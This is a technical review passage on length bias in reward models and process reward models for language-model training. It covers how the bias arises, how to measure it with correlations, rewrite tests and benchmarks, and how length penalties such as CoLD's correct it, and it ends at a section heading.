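# Removing length bias from reward models: length penalties, learned bias estimators and length-invariance training

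## Reward models and why they favour longer answers

A reward model gives a piece of text a score that should reflect its quality. Developers can sample several answers to a question from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, or they can train the language model to write answers that score higher. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Training a policy against a reward model that learned from human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

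Many reward models give higher scores to longer text even when the extra words add nothing. Length bias is the part of a score that changes with length while content and correctness stay the same. Selecting answers with a biased reward model favours padded ones, and training a policy on its scores teaches the policy to pad. Researchers have developed three main ways to remove the bias. They subtract a term that grows with length from the score, train an auxiliary model to estimate the part of the score that comes from length and remove it, or train the reward model so that its score does not depend on length. Each method is based on an assumption about how length came to affect the score, which depends on how reward models learn.

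### Scores for whole answers

A typical reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The network turns the question $q$ and the answer $x$ into a long list of numbers $h(q,x)$, its hidden representation, and a linear layer turns that list into one score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write this as

$$r(q,x) = w^\top h(q,x) + b$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant. Any property of the text that $h$ encodes can reach the score through $w$, and length is one such property.

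The training data consist of pairs. For each question there is a preferred answer $x^+$ and a rejected answer $x^-$, and nobody supplies a number for either. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which ties the probability that one answer beats another to the difference between their scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid q) = \frac{\exp r(q,x_1)}{\exp r(q,x_1) + \exp r(q,x_2)} = \sigma\big(r(q,x_1) - r(q,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

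Training maximises the likelihood of the observed preferences, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(q,x^+) - r(q,x^-)\big)$$

If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.50 and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

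Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a question leaves the loss unchanged, so a score means nothing on its own. The loss also doesn't depend on why the preferred answer won. If that answer is both more accurate and forty words longer, a model that tracks accuracy and a model that counts words will both reduce the loss on the pair. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

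### Scores for single steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, which is a complete chain of reasoning steps with a final answer. It learns from labelled steps instead of pairs of answers. Most of the labels used in research on length bias come from two datasets.

PRM800K contains 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. The other dataset needs no human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model continue eight times from each step of a sampled solution, and labelled the step positive if at least one continuation reached the known answer. They also describe using the fraction of successful continuations as the label, but they trained on the all-or-nothing version. This gave them about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and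 270,000 for MATH.

A good label in PRM800K means that a person judged the step to be good, while in Math-Shepherd it means that a model continuing the solution from that step could still reach the right answer. A clumsy or even mistaken step can therefore get a good label in Math-Shepherd if the model recovers from it.

With a label $y_j$ of 1 or 0 for step $j$ and a predicted score $r_j$, the usual training loss over a solution of $K$ steps is cross-entropy:

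$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big[\, y_j \log r_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-r_j) \,\big]$$

The score itself comes from the model's ordinary word prediction. The model reads the question and all steps up to and including step $j$, and then assigns a raw number, a logit, to each possible next token. Only two tokens count, one that stands for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, use a plus and a minus sign; *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the two words themselves. A softmax over the two logits gives

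$$r_j = \frac{\exp(l_+)}{\exp(l_+) + \exp(l_-)} = \sigma(l_+ - l_-)$$

With logits of 3 and 1, the score is 0.88. The calculation uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model, but compares two labels for one step instead of two answers. A PRM score therefore has a meaning on its own, as an estimate of the probability that the step deserves the good label.

### From step scores to a choice

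Best-of-N means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. A reward model for whole answers scores each answer once it is complete. A PRM can do the same, or it can steer a solution while the policy is still writing it.

Step selection means choosing among candidate next steps by their scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes a common form, beam search, which keeps K unfinished solutions, has the policy propose M next steps for each, scores all the extended versions, and keeps the best K for the next round. Solution selection means choosing among complete solutions, and it needs a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number.

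The rule matters more than one might expect. For example, three-step solution A could have step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, while three-step solution B has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.34 | A |
| Last step | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.70 | A |

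The minimum ranks a solution by its weakest step, because one error ruins a proof. The product treats the scores as probabilities and gives the probability that every step is right. Both methods sound reasonable, but here they rank different solutions first.

Papers also differ in how they combine step scores in practice. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, as do Zheng and colleagues. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those with other real-valued scores, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score. For PRMs that judge solutions containing images, the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules in *Grounding the Score* (2026). In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean performed slightly better than the minimum, and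 the maximum performed far worse, but the method uses the minimum by default because of the weakest-link argument.

Differences in the training labels explain some of this disagreement. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the right rule depends on how the labels were made. If a score estimates whether a single step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense. If the labels come from continuing the solution and checking the answer, each score already predicts whether the whole solution will succeed, and the last score uses the most information. In the paper's experiments, the last-step rule did clearly better than the product and minimum for PRMs trained on labels of the Math-Shepherd type, but worse than both for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Taken at face value, this counts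 against Wang and colleagues' use of the minimum rule for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data.

### How length gets into the score

According to the standard explanation, reward models that score whole answers come to rely on length because it is easy to learn and predicts annotators' preferences better than chance. Annotators often prefer the longer of two answers, partly because longer answers often contain more, such as another reason, an example or a caveat. Models have more difficulty learning whether this extra content is true and useful.

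In the best-known test of this account, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, a small open model, on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled examples of long-form question answering. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, which was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the losing reply.

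They then took sets of eight answers to the same question and measured within-prompt correlation, the correlation between score and length within each set. They also trained a policy against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
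| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
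| Win rate after PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The longer answer won only 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, but the resulting reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model's length bias was much stronger than the imbalance in its training data.

To find out why reward models favour longer answers, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over successive passes through the data. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs with large gaps, the longer answer was the preferred one. When the model confidently scored the wrong answer higher, that answer was the longer one in the large majority of cases. Most of what the model learned seems to have come from a small set of easy pairs,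 which led it to favour longer answers.

Balancing the data does not reliably remove length bias. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Part of that drop is due to training on less data, but it suggests that the WebGPT model had learned little besides length.

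Annotators' preferences cannot explain the length bias in RLCD, which has no annotators but favours long answers most strongly of the three datasets. Presumably, a model instructed to be unhelpful writes less. Length bias can come from how a dataset is built as easily as from annotators' preferences.

The test with a reward made of length alone is the part of the paper that people remember. Singhal and colleagues took the reward model out and gave the policy the reward

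$$R^*(x) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(x)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The policy learned nothing about content from this reward, and its win rates still came within two points of those from the learned reward model on all three datasets.

The simulated annotators may also favour long answers, in which case the test would only show that two biased judges agree. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In the last row of the table, picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than training on length did on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and on RLCD (117 against 98), but those longer answers won less often. So training on length changed something besides length. They guess that the KL penalty, a term in PPO that keeps the policy close to its starting point,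 prevented padding such as repetition and pushed the policy towards fuller description. Without that penalty, the win rates dropped to 53% and 51% on these two datasets. The result still shows that the learned reward models added very little that a word counter could not, at least for small models and by this measure.

### Reward models since 2025

Developers have reacted, and current whole-answer models behave differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of the widely used RewardBench2 ranking. Each model compared an incorrect answer to a GSM8K question with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a wordier version of the same correct answer, about 477 words long. An unbiased model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did.

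The direction of the bias varied between models, though. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small pre-2023 network, rewarded the wordier version. Several newer models penalised it, so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this curation went too far.

The effect has also shrunk. Across the five models, the average absolute within-prompt correlation was 0.10 on general prompts and 0.076 on GSM8K, compared with between 0.55 and 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' work. The comparison is loose because the prompts, policies and models differed, but the drop is too large for those differences alone to explain. The pattern is less clear in the pooled correlation, which is calculated over all answers to all questions. It was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and still 0.267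 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues class as overcorrected. A model can penalise verbosity and still have a positive pooled correlation, because the longer answers in a mixed collection may also be better or may answer different questions.

Liu and colleagues reported worse results in September 2026. On a test set of human preferences in which style pulls against the preferred answer, five reward models chose correctly between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every pair in that set is hard by design, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. They also cover style in general, including confidence and flattery as well as length. Length tends to occur alongside other surface features, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats two of these, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks,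 as separate biases.

All whole-answer reward models are still sensitive to length, but they no longer all score longer answers higher, so the direction of the effect has to be checked for each model.

There is less direct evidence for PRMs, but it also shows a preference for length. Zheng and colleagues lengthened reasoning steps without changing their meaning or correctness, and existing PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores. Annotators' choices between pairs of answers cannot explain this, because PRMs such as these train on labelled steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that length and correctness may be correlated in the training data, because very short steps often fail to convey any valid reasoning. This is plausible, but they do not report measuring it in PRM800K or Math-Shepherd.

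### Three places where length acts in a PRM

A reward model that scores the whole answer produces one score that length can affect. In a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, length can affect the result through the number of tokens in a step, the number of steps, and the rule that combines the step scores. These effects can act in opposite directions.

Zheng and colleagues varied the number of tokens per step. If padding raises a step's score, it helps the solution under any of the usual rules, but especially little padding is needed under the minimum. In the example above, solution A loses to solution B because its third step scores 0.60. Padding that step enough to raise its score to 0.72 would put A ahead without changing the mathematics. Step selection is most directly exposed to this effect because the candidates in each round are single steps continuing the same partial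 solution, so only the new step's length differs between them.

Splitting an answer into more steps can lower its overall score from a process reward model (PRM), even if the token count stays the same. Suppose a policy writes the same argument once in three steps and once in six, and the PRM gives every step 0.9. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.73 for the first version and 0.53 for the second, while the minimum and the mean are 0.9 for both. When step scores vary, the minimum also tends to fall as steps are added, because each new step is another chance of a low score.

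The effect of filler steps depends on the rule for combining step scores. Suppose solution A gains three steps before its last one that only restate the question, and each scores 0.98. The mean rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and the geometric mean from 0.79 to 0.88, while the product falls slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46. The minimum stays at 0.60. The last-step rule also gives 0.60, unless the added text changes the PRM's score for the final step, which is possible because the PRM reads everything up to that point. The same padding can therefore raise the solution's score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on a choice that many papers leave to an appendix. A correction that acts only on the tokens within a step changes neither that choice nor the number of steps.

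## Defining and measuring a spurious length effect

A proof with eight necessary steps is longer than the same proof with two steps missing, and a good reward model should score it higher because the extra text improves the proof. If someone then pads the complete proof with restatements until it is twice as long and the score rises again, the second rise is length bias. The two rises look the same on a plot of score against length, but a correction that removed both would push the reward model towards incomplete proofs.

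Padding shouldn't change a PRM's score, because the score estimates whether a step is correct, and restating a step doesn't affect that. The target is less clear for a model that scores whole answers. A reader can reasonably prefer the shorter of two chat answers with the same content, so a developer may want the padded one to score slightly lower, but still higher than a wrong answer.

### The causal graph

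Zheng and colleagues draw this distinction with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their paper introduces CoLD, a correction for PRMs with three parts: a length penalty, a bias estimator (an auxiliary model that estimates the length bias), and joint training of the estimator and the PRM to make the PRM's scores independent of length. The graph has five variables: the reasoning step $S$, its length $L$, its logical correctness $C$, noise $N$ (other influences, such as fluency) and the PRM's score $P$. The arrows form three paths:

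$$S \to C \to P, \qquad S \to L \to P, \qquad N \to P$$

An ideal PRM would use only the path through correctness. The path through length is the bias.

The paper's list of contributions calls length a "confounding factor", but in the graph length is a mediator between the step and the score. A confounder is a common cause of two other variables, as age is of grey hair and high blood pressure. Length has only one outgoing arrow, to the score, so it isn't a confounder. The step is the common cause of length and correctness.

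The looser usage is partly defensible, because estimating how correctness affects the score requires dealing with the indirect route $C \leftarrow S \to L \to P$, and holding length fixed closes that route. But the difference matters when deciding what to remove. Removing everything that passes through length is safe only if length affects the score directly and in no other way. Zheng and colleagues write that length and correctness have no direct causal link, but also that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. If shortness is what makes those steps fail, the graph needs an arrow from $L$ to $C$, and a good PRM should keep the part of the length effect that passes through correctness.

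Length also cannot be changed on its own. The text of a step determines both its length and its correctness, so changing the length requires changing the text, and there are many ways to do that. The measured effect of length will therefore depend on how the extra words are added. Fluency is also a property of the text, although the graph treats it as a separate cause.

### The counterfactual definition

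Zheng and colleagues define length bias as the undesired change in a PRM's output when a step's length varies while its meaning and correctness stay fixed. In their notation, $P_{c,n,\ell}$ is the score of a step with correctness $c$, noise $n$ and length $\ell$, and an asterisk marks a reference value that stands for the variable's influence having been taken away. The total effect and the length effect are

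$$E_{\text{total}} = P_{c,n,\ell} - P_{c^*,n^*,\ell^*}, \qquad E_{L\to P} = P_{c^*,n^*,\ell} - P_{c^*,n^*,\ell^*}$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part they want to keep:

$$E_{C,N\to P} = P_{c,n,\ell} - P_{c^*,n^*,\ell}$$

For example, suppose a step scores 0.90. It would score 0.60 with the correctness signal removed and the length unchanged, and 0.50 with the length also set to its reference value. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, the length effect is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.30 is due to correctness and noise together.

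The formula measures something slightly different from the verbal definition. The definition varies length while keeping the step's actual correctness, whereas the formula varies length after removing the correctness signal. The two agree only if extra length adds the same amount to every step's score. PRM scores don't meet this condition because they come from a logistic curve. For example, padding that adds 0.5 to the gap between the two logits raises a score of 0.50 to 0.62, but a score of 0.88 only to 0.92.

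Experimenters can measure the effect in the verbal definition by lengthening real steps. The formula requires the score of a step stripped of all meaning but unchanged in length, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe such a step.

### Correlations between score and length

The easiest way to measure a length effect is to score a collection of existing answers with the reward model and correlate the scores with the answers' lengths. The result depends heavily on which answers the collection includes.

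| | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 100 tokens, score 2 | 200 tokens, score 1 |
| Question B | 500 tokens, score 5 | 600 tokens, score 4 |

The pooled correlation over all four answers is about +0.84, which looks like a strong preference for length, but the within-prompt correlation is −1 for both questions. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same question, so it would pick the shorter answer both times.

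The pooled figure is positive because question B has both longer answers and higher scores. The straight line that best fits the four points rises by about 0.65 per 100 tokens. A developer who subtracted that trend from the scores would make them worse, widening the shorter answer's lead from 1 point to about 1.65.

The pooled correlation has a more basic problem for reward models trained on pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry loss is unaffected by a constant added to the scores of all answers to a question, so training does not determine how scores for one question compare with scores for another. Because the pooled correlation depends on those comparisons, two reward models could agree on every choice between answers to the same question and still have very different pooled correlations.

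Published evaluations still use pooled figures. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, correlated score with length over the answers in the RM-Bench benchmark and do not mention grouping them by question. The correlation was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for their debiased one. In the standard model's training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the question). Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned to favour length even though longer answers were not preferred in the data. They may be right, but a pooled figure cannot establish this, as questions A and B show.

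PRM scores can be compared across questions because each one estimates a probability, but pooling them still gives a misleading measure of length bias. Hard problems may need longer steps and also produce more wrong ones. The pooled correlation between length and score could then be negative even for a PRM that scores every step higher when it is padded. In step selection, the relevant comparison is among the candidates for a single next step.

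Within-prompt correlation is the better of the two measures, but it doesn't hold content fixed. If the shorter responses to a question skip part of the derivation and reach the wrong answer, even a perfect scorer will show a positive correlation between length and score. The figures of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported therefore mix bias with whatever real advantage the longer responses had. A correlation also doesn't measure how many points a hundred extra tokens add, which determines whether length can change which response the scorer prefers.

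### Lengthened copies

Varying length while holding content fixed requires writing new text. Zheng and colleagues took solutions to problems from two mathematics datasets, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, and lengthened them either by repeating each step word for word or by having a DeepSeek language model rewrite it more verbosely. They instructed the model to expand the text slightly, keep the same number of steps and leave mistakes uncorrected. Because the number of steps stays constant, the test can't detect any effect of adding steps.

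In one of their examples, a step that begins "Figure out $r$" becomes "Determine the value of $r$", followed by the same calculation in fuller sentences. They compared 300 randomly chosen pairs of original and expanded sentences by hand and judged that 95.3% kept their meaning. That rate is good for single sentences, but errors add up over a whole solution. If each step of a five-step solution independently had a 4.7% chance of changing meaning, about 21% of the lengthened solutions would contain at least one altered step. Under the minimum rule, one step can decide the score.

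As evidence that PRMs score the longer versions higher, the paper presents two side-by-side plots of scores and lengths, one for the original steps and one for the DeepSeek rewrites. The plots make the direction of the effect clear but not its size per token.

Zheng and colleagues also built a test set with 16 solutions per question: eight originals and a lengthened copy of each. A faithful copy is correct only when its original is, so a PRM can choose shorter solutions with no change in accuracy by always picking the original over its copy.

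A rewrite can also change more than length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem for whole-answer reward models. They took film reviews, misspelled 30% of the words in the reviews that began with a vowel, and measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. It should have no effect. One misspelled review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

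Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and it scored −5.6 again. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, since both have clean spelling. For length, a researcher would shorten a long answer $y$, lengthen the result, and compare those two versions:

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{short}),\text{long})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,\text{short})\big)$$

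Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $\text{Re}$ is the rewriting model. Short originals go through the same procedure in the opposite order, and the average of all the differences is the estimated effect of length.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a sentiment classifier, whose output should have little to do with length. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple difference between the average scores of long and short reviews grew as this imbalance increased. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

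They then applied the method to several leading reward models of the time and found much smaller length effects than those estimated from the simple difference in averages. They conclude that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. This seriously challenges evidence that pools answers to different questions. It is a weaker objection to the evidence from Singhal and colleagues, who compared answers to the same question and also saw answers grow longer when they trained policies on the scores.

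The double rewrite assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of length. The first assumption is easy to accept for typos but harder for length. A model asked to expand an answer may add an explanation, and one asked to shorten it may drop a caveat, so the changes in content can depend on the direction of the rewrite. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective.

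Zheng and colleagues' plot compares originals with single rewrites, so some of the increase in score could come from DeepSeek's more polished prose. Scoring shortened versions of the rewrites would show how much. Repeating the original text word for word avoids this problem, but a PRM may score repeated text lower because it is odd. If rewriting and repetition raised scores by similar amounts per token, the case for a pure length effect would be much stronger.

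Even a perfect copy test measures only how the score responds to padding. How often length changes the winner in practice also depends on how much real candidates differ in length and how far apart their scores are.

### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

Another approach is to collect pairs in which the better answer is plainer and count how often the reward model scores it higher. RM-Bench contains right and wrong answers at three levels of style, from concise to detailed with Markdown formatting. Its hard split consists of the three combinations in which the right answer is at a lower level than the wrong one.

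*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark built with controlled edits that inject a particular bias into answers. The paper reports that such biases remain common both in models that write out a verdict and in models that output a score, including recent large ones.

For *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues used both benchmarks and added Arena-StyleConflict, the test set of human preferences mentioned earlier. They took its 1,000 pairs from a public collection of votes on chatbot answers. In each pair one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown formatting, but the voter preferred the other one. These are the results for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before any correction:

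| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, hard split | 52.5% | 44.6%, 60.0% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven subsets | 67.0% | 57.8%, 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 20.3%, 50.7% |

Average accuracy on the hard split of RM-Bench is close to chance, but it varies widely by domain. Mean accuracy was 84.7% on safety questions, 40.9% on mathematics, 32.4% on code and 26.1% on chat. On chat questions, the models chose the wrong but more elaborate answer about three times out of four. Four of the five models scored below 50% on mathematics, the domain that matters most for choosing between solutions, while InternLM2-7B reached 66.8%.

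Which models appear least biased also depends on the benchmark. InternLM2-7B had the highest accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict and the lowest on JudgeBiasBench. A small Skywork model built on Qwen3-1.7B came first on the other two benchmarks but scored only 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict. This must be partly because the benchmarks cover different things. Only one of the seven JudgeBiasBench subsets is about length. Others cover flattery, assertiveness and appeals to authority, and the published figure is an average over all seven.

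A high score on these tests does not show that a model is unbiased. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would get 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, so an overcorrected reward model of the kind Fein and colleagues found could also score very well. Comparing accuracy on these tests with accuracy on the opposite case, where the right answer is the more elaborate one, addresses this problem. RM-Bench includes the opposite case, but its hard split leaves it out. Lamparth and colleagues argue that no score on fixed test data can certify a correction.

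Another problem with Arena-StyleConflict is that human votes determine which pairs it includes. Voters make mistakes, so a set made up only of votes for the shorter answer will include pairs where the longer one was better. A perfect judge of quality would lose points on those pairs.

All three benchmarks compare whole answers, so they provide no direct evidence about how a PRM treats a longer step.

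### Why preference data cannot settle the question

When length and quality always rise together in the training data, it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the length effect is spurious. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer makes one more useful point than the rejected one, and that each point takes 40 words. One reward model adds 1 to the score for each useful point. Another ignores content and adds 0.025 per word. A third adds 0.5 per useful point and 0.0125 per word. All three score the preferred answer exactly 1 higher in every pair. Their scores would differ if an answer had 40 words of padding, which would add 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively, but the training data contain no such answer.

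In real data, answers sometimes differ in length but make the same number of useful points. Comparing such answers helps to estimate how much annotators favour longer ones, but not why. Annotators may value a thoroughness that nobody measured, or length itself may impress them, and their votes would look the same in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the question and all the other measured features. Whether length counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features were measured. If nobody measured completeness, length will stand in for it and count as relevant. They acknowledge that length can carry several influences at once, so their definition may classify it as relevant whenever it correlates with true quality. Separating the useful part of length's effect from the useless part requires something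 beyond preference data, such as deliberate edits to the text, trusted quality labels, or an assumption about what stays constant across datasets.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the step labels used to train PRMs, which are supposed to record correctness instead of taste, already contain a bias towards verbosity, and that truly unbiased labels are practically impossible to obtain. Length and correctness can be hard to separate in labels of the Math-Shepherd type. A long step that carries out two operations correctly leaves less for the continuing model to get wrong, so it is more likely to receive a positive label than a short step that carries out one. Whether a PRM should keep that advantage depends on whether its developers want the score to measure the step's correctness or the solution's chance of success.

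## Subtracting a length penalty from the score

The simplest correction needs no new model and no retraining. It charges each step or answer a fixed amount per token and takes the charge off the score:

$$r'(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. Subtracting the same amount for every token cancels the bias only if each extra token raises the score by that amount, whatever the text is. The difficult part is choosing $\alpha$.

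### How strong the penalty should be

Suppose a PRM scores three candidates for the next step. Two are equally correct, but one is three times as long as the other. The third is short and wrong.

| Candidate | Tokens | Raw score | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, long | 120 | 0.94 | 0.928 | 0.82 | −0.26 |
| Correct, short | 40 | 0.92 | 0.916 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
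| Wrong | 20 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.08 | −0.10 |

The two correct steps differ by 0.02 in score and 80 tokens in length, so their order flips once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.02 / 80 = 0.00025. The long correct step falls below the wrong one once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.84 / 100 = 0.0084, as it does at $\alpha$ = 0.01. The short correct step would still rank first, but for steps that need a long calculation, every correct candidate may be long.

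The useful values in this example therefore lie between 0.00025 and 0.0084. Both limits are a difference in score divided by a difference in length, so they depend on the units of the score. If the same PRM reported its scores out of 100, both limits would be 100 times higher. A PRM's scores all lie between 0 and 1, which means that at $\alpha$ = 0.01 a difference of 100 tokens outweighs any possible difference in score. For a whole-answer reward model whose scores spread over twenty points, the same charge might be reasonable. (A correction that multiplies the score by a length factor, as the training method GR³ does, scales along with the score.)

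Even for one PRM, a single $\alpha$ may not fit all steps. Because of the logistic curve, the same padding raises a middling score more than a high one. If 50 tokens of padding add 0.5 to the gap between the PRM's two logits, cancelling the rise takes an $\alpha$ of about 0.0024 at a score of 0.50 but only about 0.0009 at 0.88. Subtracting 0.01 per token from the logit gap would cancel it in both cases, but Zheng and colleagues subtract their penalty from the score after the logistic function has been applied.

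Under the minimum rule, a penalty on step length also rewards splitting a step into shorter ones. At $\alpha$ = 0.001, the long correct step drops from 0.94 to 0.82. If the policy writes the same content as two 60-token steps that each score 0.94 before the penalty, both drop only to 0.88, and so does their minimum. The solution gets a higher score for the same number of tokens.

A single penalty value transfers poorly across whole-answer models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same penalty of 0.001 points per character to 33 reward models. The penalty noticeably improved overall accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The paper then used eight length-biased reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The same penalty made the ranking from InternLM2-7B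 worse and had no effect on the one from Eurus-RM-7B.

Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to differences in the scales on which reward models score and in the data. In 60% of the RewardBench pairs, the two answers differ by less than 600 characters, so the penalty lowers the longer one's score by at most 0.6 points, but fewer than 40% of the AlpacaEval comparisons are that close in length. A developer would therefore have to retune $\alpha$ for each reward model and each kind of answer.

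The sign of $\alpha$ can also be wrong. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested already scored wordy correct answers too low. A positive $\alpha$ would lower those scores further, so such a model would need a bonus for length.

### CoLD's test of five values

Zheng and colleagues include a linear penalty in CoLD as a safeguard. Their bias estimator, a neural network, may become unreliable on steps much longer than those in its training data, whereas the linear penalty keeps growing with length. They tried five values of $\alpha$ on solutions from three policies. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy averaged over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, with the mean length of the chosen solutions in brackets.

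| α | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 53.7% (200) | 35.3% (209) | 32.6% (192) |
| 0.01 | 56.8% (202) | 40.7% (212) | 38.5% (196) |
| 0.001 | 60.6% (222) | 47.9% (248) | 44.4% (232) |
| 0.0001 | 61.5% (258) | 49.3% (308) | 45.9% (276) |
| 0.00001 | 60.6% (281) | 48.1% (327) | 44.9% (310) |

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.0001 gave the highest average accuracy for all three policies. Values ten times larger or smaller lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so Zheng and colleagues call the method robust within a reasonable range. Beyond that range accuracy fell quickly, by 7.8 points for Llama-3-70B and by 14 for MetaMath-Mistral-7B at $\alpha$ = 0.1. The chosen solutions were barely shorter at 0.1 than at 0.01, which suggests that length already determined most choices at 0.01.

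At its best value, the penalty is very light. An extra 100 tokens lowers the score by only 0.01, and the penalty would not reverse the ranking of the two correct steps in the example above. It mostly affects the ranking of candidates with nearly equal scores, which are common in this test because half of the 16 candidates are lengthened copies of the other half.

For MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the best $\alpha$ differed between the two datasets, which the averages don't show. With the same policy and reward model, $\alpha$ = 0.001 was better than 0.0001 on MATH500 (38.8% against 37.2%) but worse on GSM-Plus (56.9% against 61.4%).

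These numbers do not apply to a plain PRM with a penalty. The sweep ran with the bias estimator and joint training, and in CoLD's ablation the penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions but barely changed average accuracy. CoLD also multiplies the PRM's score by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting the penalty, which shrinks the differences between scores, so the same $\alpha$ has more influence than it would on the raw scores. The main results use the $\alpha$ that did best in this sweep, on the same test questions, so part of its lead of about a point over the neighbouring values could be luck.

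### Penalties inside the training loss

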